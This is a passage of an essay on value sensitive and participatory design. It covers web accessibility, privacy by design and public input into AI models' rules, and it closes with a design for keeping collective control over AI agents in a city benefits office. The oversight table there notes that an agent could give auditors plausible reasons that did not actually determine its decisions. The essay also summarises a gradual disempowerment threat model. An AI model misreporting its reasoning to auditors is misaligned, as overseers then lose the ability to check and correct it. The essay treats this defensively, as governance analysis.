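W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* derives the 4.5 to 1 threshold from older display standards, which recommended at least 3 to 1 for people with ordinary sight. Researchers had found that people with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, so W3C multiplied 3 by 1.5 to get 4.5. The same reasoning for 20/80 vision gives about 7 to 1, the level AAA requirement.

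A critic can therefore dispute a particular step, such as the baseline of 3 or the size of the loss. Choosing whose eyesight to design for is a value judgement, much like deciding how much space is enough for a hen. W3C assumes that people with sight worse than 20/80 usually have software that increases contrast.

Even this criterion misses some faint text. Browsers smooth the edges of letters, so a very thin font can look much paler than its specified colour. W3C acknowledges that such text can pass and still be hard to read, and encourages designers to exceed the minimum.

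### What the law has achieved

Governments have promoted accessibility both as customers and as lawmakers. Since 1998, US law has required federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology, so a supplier can lose a contract if blind staff can't use its software. In the EU, the European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to many products and services, including online shops, banking, e-books and ticket machines. Companies generally follow a European technical standard that incorporates WCAG. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) notes that breaking the law can now have serious financial and legal consequences.

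Most popular websites still have home pages that fail automated accessibility checks. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, tests the home pages of the top million websites every year. It found detectable failures on 97.8% of them in 2019, 94.8% in 2025 and 95.9% in 2026 (Ott, *this still not for everyone*). According to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026), the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in the last year. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Cutmore, 2026) links the setback to more complex pages and a growing reliance on automation and AI.

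Low contrast was the most common failure in the 2025 survey, affecting 79.1% of pages, even though free software can detect it in seconds. Ignorance of the test therefore can't fully explain the failures. HTTP Archive notes that popular automated tools each detect fewer than half of accessibility errors, so the true failure rate must be higher than the survey found.

The 2026 figures are weak evidence of the European law's effect, because the scan took place only eight months after the law began to apply and many of the sites have no European customers. But sites whose owners face stronger demands do seem to have fewer errors. WebAIM (2025) found an average of 19.6 errors on home pages with US government addresses and 71.2 on shopping sites. The law may explain only part of this gap. For example, government pages usually carry no adverts, and pages with adverts tended to have more errors.

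### What blind users found

Meeting the guidelines would also leave many problems unsolved. In *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, Power, Freire and colleagues (2012) asked 32 blind people to carry out ordinary tasks, such as booking concert tickets or finding out about council tax, on 16 websites. Ten people tried each site with a screen reader, thought aloud as they went, and rated how serious each problem was when they met it.

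The users encountered problems 1,383 times. The researchers checked each problem against WCAG 2.0 and found a clearly relevant criterion for only 50.4% of them. Two of the largest groups of problems had no clearly relevant criterion. In one group, with 99 cases, users found information on a page where they had not expected it. In the other, with 88 cases, they followed a link to a page where they could reasonably expect the information, but it was missing. For instance, a museum's page about an object might not say which room the object was in.

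In 8.4% of all cases, the site met the relevant criterion but the user still had the problem. Some sites provided written descriptions of their videos, which satisfied the guidelines at level A, but users wanted spoken descriptions while the video played.

Power and colleagues argue convincingly that accessibility guidelines should cover usability problems that affect everybody, such as a badly organised website, because blind users rate these problems as more serious than sighted users do. A sighted person can glance over a page in seconds, while a blind person may have to listen to much of it before learning that they are in the wrong place.

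The study also found no significant difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and those that did not. This result is weak because only four of the 16 sites fully conformed, and the researchers counted three near misses as conforming. Sites that broke more criteria did tend to cause more problems per user, with a correlation of 0.54, so the criteria measure something that matters to blind people. W3C has added criteria since 2012, so the share of problems they cover may have changed.

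Most of the guidelines are harder to check than contrast, and testers disagree about many of the criteria. Power and colleagues cite an experiment in which 49 people evaluated pages against WCAG 2.0. For half the criteria, the evaluators did not reach 80% agreement on whether a page had a problem, and the experts among them missed 32% of the real problems.

### Privacy by design

Ann Cavoukian, then privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, introduced the term "privacy by design" and set out seven principles for it, including that organisations should consider privacy from the start, protect people who never change a setting, and allow independent checks. Data protection commissioners from many countries endorsed the idea in 2010. Until then, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Preliminary Opinion on privacy by design* (2018), many organisations had treated privacy as a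 matter for lawyers, who wrote long policies that had little effect on what engineers built.

An engineer told to be proactive about privacy in a road-toll system would still not know what to build. Three researchers who design such systems, Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz, made this criticism in 2011. In a talk of the same year, summarised in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), Diaz said the principles "remain vague" and proposed that engineers start by minimising data. Two systems showed how:

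- **Electronic petitions:** the organiser needs to know that each signature comes from a different, eligible person, but not who the person is. Cryptography can prove the one without revealing the other.
- **Road tolls:** the operator must know who to bill, but it doesn't need a record of every journey. The car's own computer can work out the charge and send the total, with cryptographic evidence that the sum is right.

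The same principle therefore leads designers to hide a person's identity in one system and their movements in the other. Troncoso (2017) used both cases again to teach engineers how to reason about privacy. The term "minimising data" is slightly misleading for the toll system, because the car still records the whole journey and the designers instead minimise what the operator learns.

Diaz also warned against turning the method into a checklist that companies could tick off without reducing the risks. This makes it hard to develop a transferable practice, because engineers needed more definite instructions, but the two systems depended on expert judgement about what each was for.

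### From Article 25 to techniques

Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) made data protection by design a legal duty in May 2018. It applies to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must build in safeguards when designing a system and while running it, taking account of the risks, the cost and the available technology. By default, it may process only the data it needs for each purpose, and it must not make personal data public unless the person concerned chooses to.

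The duty does not apply directly to companies that only make the software, which the EDPS calls a serious limitation. A hospital is responsible for privacy in the records system it buys, even though the supplier designed it. A large health service can write privacy requirements into its contracts, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever is available.

Legal scholars also found the article vague. *The trouble with Article 25 and how to fix it* argues that it gives very little guidance on engineering, partly because the GDPR combines two aims that need different measures: giving people rights over data a company holds, and keeping the data from the company altogether. *Data Protection by Design and by Default* adds that the article is unclear to engineers and gives companies too little incentive to follow it. The official EU guidelines, as summarised in Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Publishes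 Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*, require controllers to show that their safeguards work but let them choose the indicators.

Engineers have had to find the details elsewhere. Hoepman's *Privacy Design Strategies* (2022) sets out eight strategies: minimise, separate, abstract, hide, inform, control, enforce and demonstrate. A fitness app could follow "abstract" by storing how far someone ran each week instead of every route they took. *Data Protection Engineering* (2022), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers more specific techniques, including k-anonymity and differential privacy.

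A data set is k-anonymous if each person's identifying details, such as age and postcode, match those of at least k − 1 other people in it. With k = 5, someone who knows a neighbour's age and postcode can't use them to narrow the search to fewer than five records. But if those records all list the same illness, they reveal the neighbour's diagnosis.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the published results. Take any two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record, and any set S of possible results. A procedure M is differentially private if:

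Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, adding someone's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. Engineers usually achieve this by adding random noise, and they can prove that a procedure stays within the limit. A smaller ε protects people better but makes the statistics less accurate, and somebody still has to decide how small it should be. The guarantee covers only individuals. An insurer could learn from differentially private statistics that a small town has a high cancer rate, then raise premiums for everyone who lives there.

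*Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) observed that researchers had shown that such techniques worked, but that only a few, such as encryption, had become standard in system design.

Large fines may change this. In December 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta a total of €251 million over a 2018 breach in which attackers got into Facebook accounts, according to its *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*. Candid.Technology reports that €130 million of this was for failing to build data protection into the design and €110 million was for failing to limit processing by default. A vaguely worded law can therefore make bad design expensive, but this penalty came six years after the breach, whereas a web designer who chooses pale grey text can learn of the mistake the same afternoon.

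### Values levers

Engineers sometimes adopt a value before any regulator forces them to. Shilton (2013), in *Finding Values Levers*, studied how this happens by working alongside two groups of engineers, one in a laboratory developing phone software that tracked people's locations, habits and behaviour, and the other designing a new internet architecture.

Shilton found that certain everyday activities led engineers to discuss values and agree to treat them as design criteria, and called these activities values levers. In the phone laboratory, for example, engineers tried the tracking software on themselves, and seeing their own movements on a map made it harder to dismiss privacy as somebody else's concern. Applying for approval from the university's ethics board also prompted discussion. Laboratory leaders and advocates could strengthen these levers by making time for the conversations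 and acting on them.

Values levers require few resources, and most teams already do something similar, such as trying out early versions of their own products. But both groups were doing research and faced less pressure to make a profit than a company would. Shilton also advocated for values while observing the work, so a team without such an advocate might not have the same conversations. The fieldwork can explain how engineers came to care about a value, but it cannot show how often this leads to a better product.

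Technology workers who care about values may achieve little if someone else makes the decisions. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) argues that individual workers often lack decision-making power, while those who have it often respond to financial incentives. It therefore recommends changing company processes, building communities of people who advocate for values at work, and working on law and policy, as well as making design tools.

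### What VSD and PD lacked

For usability, accessibility and privacy, engineers have something to measure, a product can fail, and someone outside the design team wants it to pass. The table compares these three values with VSD and PD.

| | What people measure | How a product can fail | Who demands it | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | Task success, time, errors and satisfaction | Too few users complete a task | Customers, and some safety regulators | Whether the task is good for people, and effects on non-users |
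| Accessibility | WCAG success criteria | A page breaks a criterion | Lawmakers and public buyers | About half the problems in Power and colleagues' study |
| Privacy | Data collected, default settings, limits such as ε | An app shares data by default | Data protection authorities | Whether the purpose is justified, and harm to groups |
| VSD | Whatever each project chooses | It breaks requirements its own team wrote | Usually only the team or its funder | Depends on the project |
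| PD | Mostly rights to information and negotiation | An employer can break an agreement, but the product itself has no test | Unions, where they are strong | Whether workers gained any control over the technology |

Demand seems to matter more than precise measurement. Accessibility has the clearest measures of the three, yet nearly all popular home pages fail accessibility checks. Different teams can come away from usability tests with very different lists of problems, but companies pay for the tests because better products sell. This comparison covers only values that engineers adopted, so it can't show how many others had good measures and disappeared anyway.

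VSD lacked both a common measure and an outside demand. It lacked a measure partly because its founders wanted an approach that would work for any value. W3C can spend years refining its rules on contrast, which then apply to every website, while a VSD team largely starts again with each new product. The founders' criteria for informed consent provided a common measure for one value, but browser makers had no legal obligation and little commercial reason to meet them.

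Nordic unions created outside demand for PD while they were strong and backed by co-determination laws. But employers had less reason to adopt PD than usability, because a more usable system helps the company that pays for it, while PD requires the company to give up some control. Better measurement would not have removed that conflict.

A measure of participation could even make things worse if it counted the wrong thing. A law requiring two workshops with employees would be easy to check, but companies could comply without acting on anything employees said. Counting the proposals that management changed or dropped would be a better measure of employees' influence, although a company that listened well from the start might have few to report.

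## Applying the methods to AI models

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains once on broad data and people then adapt to many uses. Researchers in value sensitive design and participatory design did not develop their methods for anything so general. UTOPIA's researchers could meet the newspaper workers whose tools they were designing, but the developer of a chatbot cannot list everyone it will affect. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless asked members of the public how their models should behave.

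### Where people make choices in an AI model

A model first learns from an enormous collection of text. The company building the model decides what goes into the collection, and most of the people who wrote the text had no say. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people with an indirect part in AI, including data workers, activists and developers. They describe one type, the "reluctant data contributor", whose data goes into AI systems without informed consent. In VSD, these people would count as indirect stakeholders, though the model depends on them as well as affecting them.

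The company then trains the model to behave in particular ways. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, the model revises its own answers to fit written principles and is trained to give answers that follow them. Companies also pay raters to compare answers and train the model to give the kind of answers the raters prefer.

Raters help shape the model, but they have good reason to guess what the client wants. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, draw on studies of these workers, who often face unrealistic workloads and may have to work unpaid overtime if they miss strict quality targets. Raters tend to put the client's apparent expectations before their own views, so hiring them from fifty countries may add less variety of opinion than a company hopes.

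Whoever offers the finished model to users can adjust it through a system prompt, standing instructions that take priority over what users type. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) note in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that most companies keep these instructions secret and can change them by editing the text. In July 2025, xAI edited the prompt for its Grok chatbot several times within a week, adding and removing instructions about politically incorrect claims. When Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users, an overwhelming majority wanted to know what system prompts contain. They cared most about privacy and freedom from bias.

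Affected people have had the most say over the written rules, through exercises that the companies organised or paid for.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. The organisers chose a group that roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote on each other's, but cannot reply. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. Participants submitted more than 1,100 of their own and cast about 38,000 votes, so the average person voted on fewer than 40 statements.

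Polis sorts people who vote alike into groups, in this case two, and the organisers favoured statements with strong support in both. Much like a value dam, this protects each group from principles it rejects, but it also leaves out the questions people disagree about most. For example, participants were divided over whether an AI should put individual liberty before collective welfare, so the final list did not settle the matter.

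The researchers removed duplicates, combined similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training. About half of the ideas in the public list also appeared in Anthropic's own principles. The public list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's principles more often described what to avoid.

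The researchers then trained one model on each list. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public list showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, which included age, religion and disability. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. The two models' answers reflected similar political views.

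This is good evidence that a developer can train a model on publicly chosen principles without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the participants did not judge the model as part of the tests.

The result also did not bind Anthropic. Peter and Devlin report that the company adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models. Anthropic added that principle, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution in 2024. Peter and Devlin also object that the exercise produced universal principles with no account of where they would apply. A rule favouring balanced answers suits a question about tax policy better than a question about whether the Holocaust happened.

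### OpenAI's public-input work

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It suggested questions, such as when an AI should criticise public figures, and let the teams devise their own methods. It said at the start that it did not intend the results to be binding.

The Meaning Alignment Institute asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in the situation and drafted a summary of the value behind their answer, which the participant could correct. Participants then judged whether some values were wiser than others in that situation. About 89% felt well represented, and a similar share thought the outcome was fair even if their own value did not come top. Letting people correct the summary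 is better than leaving researchers to interpret their answers afterwards. But these percentages measure only how participants felt about the process, and they might have felt the same if OpenAI had not used the results.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise, which the company ran itself. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to compare their views with the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests that OpenAI had selected. Participants also explained their choices and wrote their own criteria for a good answer.

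OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, a random ranking would have scored 50%, so the agreement was substantial but far from complete. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure may overstate support for the Spec, because the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules, as OpenAI acknowledges.

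OpenAI tried two ways of turning the answers into new rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher inferred that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

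OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. The company did not check the final proposals with participants. It also said it was less likely to accept changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of priority. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that developers and users cannot override.

OpenAI lists the small sample as a limitation, but a random sample of 1,000 would measure opinion to within about 3 percentage points. The way it selected participants is a bigger problem, since they all had to read English. Participants also judged each request separately, without considering what a permissive rule might do across millions of conversations. OpenAI reasonably gave the risk of mass political persuasion as one reason for caution, but it could have explained that risk to the participants and asked them again.

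A follow-up on OpenAI's alignment research blog used the same requests and looked more closely at the criteria. Participants rated how much each criterion mattered and could add their own, but OpenAI did not show these additions to anyone else, so nobody would learn how many other people shared a new concern. In Polis, by contrast, other participants could vote on a new statement.

| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Who turned the answers into rules or findings | Did the result bind a company? |
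|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | The organisers chose the topic, and participants wrote most of the statements | The researchers | No, but Anthropic adopted one principle |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | The team, within OpenAI's programme | Participants, with a chatbot's help | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers and models | No, but OpenAI adopted some changes |
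| Neumann and colleagues' survey of users | The researchers, based on real system prompts | The researchers | No |

On Arnstein's ladder, all four are consultation.

### What the companies' current rules allow

OpenAI revised its Spec again in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's values to use good judgement where their instructions do not cover a situation. The new version has five core values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

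According to the same article, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers may direct their applications within those boundaries, and users may direct the model's work within both sets of limits. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old one and notes that the Spec is still the only source of root-level instructions, which have the highest priority.

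Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or what future a society should choose. That limit on the model is sensible, but OpenAI makes a similar decision for many people whenever it sets a disputed default, such as how explicit a love scene may be.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said the company was investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment, but collecting feedback does not oblige a company to act on it. Since 2025 OpenAI has also let anyone copy and adapt the Spec, so a trade union could write its own version. The union would still need a model and someone to train it.

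Anthropic replaced the constitution for its AI model, Claude, in January 2026 and said it had sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Experts such as philosophers and lawyers may spot mistakes that the public would miss, but they have no mandate to speak for the people who use Claude.

### How much power AI projects give participants

Smaller AI projects also tend to stop at consultation. In 2023 Corbett and colleagues applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research on participatory AI. According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), Corbett's team found that most of this work informed or consulted people but did not share control with them. Ajmani and colleagues add that some projects in the review tried to "fix" participants' opinions, which Arnstein would have put near the bottom of the ladder.

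In the same year, Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed practitioners. Elmqvist and colleagues report that most participation came after developers had made the main decisions about the system. The field also disagreed about whether participants should have real power or only advise the designers. Delgado and colleagues did not think handing over ownership should always be the goal. This seems right for a spelling checker but harder to defend for software that helps decide whether to take a child into care.

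*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined whom 37 AI projects recruited as participants. Researchers usually approached the participants, mostly end users or people who create and label data. The developers of one tool for health workers left out patients, partly because patients were only indirectly connected to it. Most participation took place while researchers were building a data set or after the system was in use, so participants had fewer chances to question whether it should be built. The 37 projects are not a representative sample, because Kim and colleagues looked for variety and stopped when they found no new kinds of recruitment.

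Sloane and colleagues warn against "participation-washing", in which a project looks inclusive but exploits the people who take part. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Someone who corrects a chatbot's answers is participating in the first sense. If the company presents this as community involvement, it gets cheap or free labour and a good reputation without giving that person any influence over the design.

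In 2024, Young and colleagues made a related criticism of public consultations. Peter and Devlin quote their argument that public input on a model's rules gives large companies "a degree of political legitimacy" while leaving them in control. The criticism is weaker against OpenAI, which said beforehand that the 2023 grants would not bind it and published its 2025 data with a long list of weaknesses. It would be much stronger against a company that advertised its model as following the public's values on the basis of a survey it had been free to ignore.

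### Local participation and general-purpose models

Even a company that wanted to share control would have trouble doing so. Young and colleagues, as summarised by Elmqvist and colleagues, identify three conflicts between participatory projects and commercial AI. Companies develop a model centrally, while participation happens in many places. Companies define the public by categories they can count, such as age and country, while communities decide for themselves who belongs. And companies value public input for its benefit to the product, while participatory designers think people should have a say even if the product doesn't benefit.

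Suresh and colleagues describe a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much control a community can have over a foundation model. Nurses, for example, can explain what a safe answer about a drug dose looks like, but they cannot sensibly review billions of pages of training data. Suresh and colleagues propose an intermediate layer for each field, such as medicine, between the general model and particular products, which would give people who know the field something specific to discuss.

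Elmqvist and colleagues, including Susanne Bødker, who worked on UTOPIA, develop this idea into a method. They observe that training a foundation model can cost more than a billion dollars, and conclude that no community process can realistically overcome barriers of that size. So they focus on systems built on top of foundation models. A community can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or agree on how people should use it.

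Their framework takes five principles from the Nordic tradition:

- mutual learning between designers and users
- exploring alternative futures
- attention to the other tools and habits a system will join
- strengthening groups as well as individuals
- democracy

Applying value sensitive design and participatory design to AI means dealing with problems that were less acute in earlier software. Developers shape an AI system's behaviour indirectly, through examples, so users find it hard to understand or contest. Data passes through many services that users cannot trace. The same request can produce different answers, so a community has to keep deciding what counts as acceptable. It also has to decide how much work to hand over to the system, since automation saves effort but gives people fewer chances to correct mistakes.

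These differences make mock-ups less useful. A typographer could learn a lot from a cardboard screen because the real one would show the same page. A paper mock-up of a chatbot cannot show how the real one will answer questions nobody anticipated, so participants need access to a working model and a way to object after its release.

### Students who train a language model

The school project is the Aarhus group's fullest example of participants helping to shape the model itself. Many high-school teachers of students' first language saw AI mainly as a way to cheat, and felt that their subject was changing beyond their control. Bilstrup and colleagues formed a team of teachers, education researchers, language technology specialists and scholars who study literature with computers. Over several months, the team held workshops, built prototypes and taught lessons together.

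In one activity, students fine-tune a model to recognise the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales. The class practises labelling, labels the sentences, tests the model and tries to improve it. Students have to read each sentence closely and know something about the language and social norms of Andersen's time to label it well. They may disagree about whether a sentence is sad or solemn, and have to give reasons. The project combines labels from several classes to train a stronger model, which those classes can use.

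In another activity, students rate arguments from good to bad, much as a company's paid raters do, and learn how such judgements build norms into a chatbot. Other lessons use no computer. For example, students look for patterns in text by hand.

Unlike paid raters, the students discuss what the labels mean and get to use the resulting model. They also have more direct influence over its behaviour than the participants in OpenAI's survey had over ChatGPT, though only on a narrow task. They cannot change what the underlying model learned before it reached the classroom.

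The researchers kept working with one school and ran workshops for teachers elsewhere. Some teachers have begun to upload new data sets and share ways of using the tools. Elmqvist and colleagues say that learning how the models work helped teachers see AI as something they could control. They give no figures on whether students learned more or cheated less. They report that limited resources make it hard to expand beyond the pilot school.

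Participants in some of the group's other cases had less influence over the AI itself. Quality inspectors at LEGO rejected augmented-reality glasses and got a display built into a table instead, but the researchers chose the AI methods by themselves. A weather company redrew its maps in response to farmers' comments, but it owns the weather stations in the farmers' fields and the data from those stations. Elmqvist and colleagues conclude that such gains are fragile without unions, professional associations or similar bodies to defend them. Bjerknes and Bratteteig reached a similar conclusion about workplace computers in 1994.

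The cases are weak evidence that participation produces better AI. Elmqvist and colleagues describe them as illustrations, selected partly because one of the authors knew each project. But they later say the cases offer evidence of better outcomes, and that early participation saved money by preventing mistakes. None of the cases compares a participatory project with an ordinary one, so the claim about savings is a plausible guess.

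### The case for public input at the model level

The Aarhus group is right that a school cannot train a foundation model, but cost is a much smaller obstacle to changing the rules a model follows. A company can edit a system prompt in minutes, as xAI did repeatedly in one week. Collective Constitutional AI showed that a developer can train a model on different principles without making it less capable. The public lacks control over these rules mainly because the companies have not agreed to give it any.

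The company's rules also limit what a community can do locally. Neumann and colleagues explain that users' instructions have the lowest priority, below the developer's and the company's rules, which users often cannot see. The staff of a drug clinic could spend months adapting a chatbot to their work and then find that a general safety rule prevents it from discussing overdoses. Many people also use a chatbot exactly as the company supplies it, so they have no local version to help design.

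Some systems need a common set of rules. Peter and Devlin mostly favour local control, and suggest that communities could train the models that voice video game characters resembling their members. A community could then withdraw its permission if a studio misused the model. But they recommend a central process for a chatbot that advises voters, because people might hear only the views they already held if each political party ran its own. They would involve parties, citizens and independent monitors in designing one system, with a central authority to decide if those groups could not agree.

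A thousand people consulted centrally cannot represent everyone a global chatbot affects, and a majority may approve a rule that harms a minority. Requiring support from every large group, as the Polis exercise tried to do, reduces that danger but leaves the most disputed questions to the company.

People can sometimes help build the model as well. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a translation project for more than 30 African languages, in which people without formal training helped produce new data sets and tests. They also point to Apertus in Switzerland and GPT-NL in the Netherlands, language models that researchers are developing openly and with respect for legal safeguards. An elected government that funds such a model could set its rules and answer to voters for them. That would not help people who kept using a commercial chatbot.

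Existing law gives the public little power over commercial models. Under the GDPR, an organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", but Elmqvist and colleagues note that this wording leaves the organisation wide discretion. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to a regulator and, in some cases, ask for an explanation of a decision, but it gives them no part in the design.

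A developer could voluntarily go further by promising, before a consultation, to adopt any rule that wins two-thirds support in every large group, unless it publishes a specific safety reason for refusing. An outside body could choose the participants, let them add questions, and show them the final wording before they vote. Anyone could then check whether the developer had kept its promise by comparing the results with the next version of the model's rules.

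## Designing AI that preserves collective agency

People could lose influence over the institutions that use an AI model even if its developer kept every promise it made to the public about the model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen through small, useful improvements in AI, without any system turning against its users.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

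Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people not only because of elections and consumer choice, but also because they depend on people. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI did most of this work, the government could raise its revenue from companies that employ almost nobody, and a general strike would do it little harm. Citizens could still vote, but they would have less to bargain with between elections.

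Each AI system might meanwhile do exactly what its user asks, giving a minister cheaper administration or a factory owner lower costs. Competition makes the process hard to stop, because a company that keeps people in jobs AI does more cheaply will lose customers to one that doesn't. Losses can also spread from the economy to politics, since companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby against workers' rights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that reasonable individual decisions to rely on AI can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise goals.

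Collective agency is difficult to preserve with either value sensitive design or participatory design, because each works on one project at a time. Suppose 300 cities each introduce an AI system for deciding benefit claims, and local staff and claimants approve every one. Together, these projects largely determine how many people in the country still know how to run a benefits office, but no single project team has a reason to discuss this. Similarly, every new car model can pass its emissions test while the air still gets worse because there are more cars.

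### What people delegate to AI agents

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of various tasks they would hand to an agent. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), travel averaged 2.40 and mental health support 1.51. People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task, and less when they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for these other factors.

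The link with earlier use fits a pattern of gradual drift, in which each handover makes the next one easier. But the survey can't establish this, since people who like automation may simply have tried it sooner. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that participants often wanted to keep the final say. Participants explicitly asked for review, approval or control in only 8.8% of the written answers, although some may have taken this for granted. The survey covered nine areas of life, such as work and personal finance, but not civic life.

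Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used VSD to study what happens after people delegate tasks to an AI agent. With the help of a language model, they classified 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The agent had served the value at stake in 68% of posts about whether it had completed a task well, compared with 11% of posts about harm or the risk of harm. Values also mostly went unmet in posts about the work of supervising the agent.

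People who post about software on Reddit are not typical users, but the finding is a useful warning to anyone buying agents. A city that tested only how many claims an agent completed would miss most of what these users complained about. The study also shows that a VSD analysis can easily leave out collective agency. Ma and colleagues added nine values, including meaningful human control, to 12 from the standard list, but they did not add collective agency.

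### An illustrative case: a city benefits office

Public agencies are already introducing such systems. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026), agents are taking on permits and benefits claims. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) reports that Maryland has contracted with Anthropic for an assistant to help residents apply for benefits and help caseworkers verify documents, in a programme that processes more than 150,000 documents a month by hand.

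In a hypothetical example, a city's benefits office decides 4,000 housing claims a month. A claim takes a caseworker about 90 minutes, and each caseworker has 120 hours a month for casework, so the office needs 50 caseworkers. The city wants AI agents to decide most claims and plans to keep 20 caseworkers.

Before inviting bids, the city council signs an agreement with the staff union and a claimants' organisation on who decides what. Either the union or the claimants' organisation can block the launch if the system fails an agreed test, and the council can switch the agents off at any time.

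The project team then lists the people affected. Caseworkers and claimants use the system directly. It indirectly affects claimants' children, landlords waiting for rent, appeal judges, food banks and residents who may need help in the future. The team also lists the council and the electorate as groups, because if it listed only individuals, it might include each councillor as someone who reads monthly reports and overlook whether the council can still change the city's policy.

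The team uses a values hierarchy to divide collective agency into six norms. The council must be able to understand, contest, change and withdraw the system. Caseworkers must retain their individual skill and be able to keep the service running without the agents. The team then writes requirements for each norm.

| Norm | Requirement | Test | Main cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
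| Understand | An auditor can find the rule and facts behind any decision within 30 minutes, without the supplier's help | An outside auditor tries 50 random decisions each quarter and must succeed on 45 | Up to 25 hours of auditing a quarter | The agent gives a plausible reason that did not determine the decision |
| Contest | A caseworker decides every refusal, and a different caseworker decides any appeal within 15 working days | Testers plant 40 wrong refusals a month, and caseworkers must catch 36 | About 570 hours a month | Supervisors tell staff which cases are planted |
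| Change | The agents apply a new rule within 10 working days of the council's decision | Once a year the council picks a practice rule without warning and checks 100 test claims | A separate copy of the system for testing | The supplier keeps its best engineers free for the test |
| Keep individual skill | Caseworkers decide a random 10% of claims without AI | Reviewers who don't know who decided each claim check that accuracy is within 5 percentage points of its level before the agents arrived | 600 hours a month | Caseworkers consult a chatbot on their phones |
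| Keep the service running | With the agents off for five days, staff decide urgent claims within 24 hours and 80 claims a day in total | Two surprise drills a year | About 600 delayed claims per drill | Managers pick a quiet week |
| Withdraw | The city can change supplier within 90 days | Once a year a second supplier has 90 days to rebuild the service from exported records, then must decide 190 of 200 old claims correctly | The second supplier's fee | Both suppliers depend on the same underlying model |

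The thresholds are starting points for negotiation. A council could reasonably reserve 5% or 20% of claims for unaided work, as long as it decides before seeing the results.

Some requirements conflict with other values. Claimants whose cases staff handle unaided might wait longer, so the team moves their claims to the front of the queue and, as a minimum, requires every payment to meet the legal deadline. Staff could instead practise on closed cases, which would delay nobody but give them no experience of phoning a worried tenant about a missing document.

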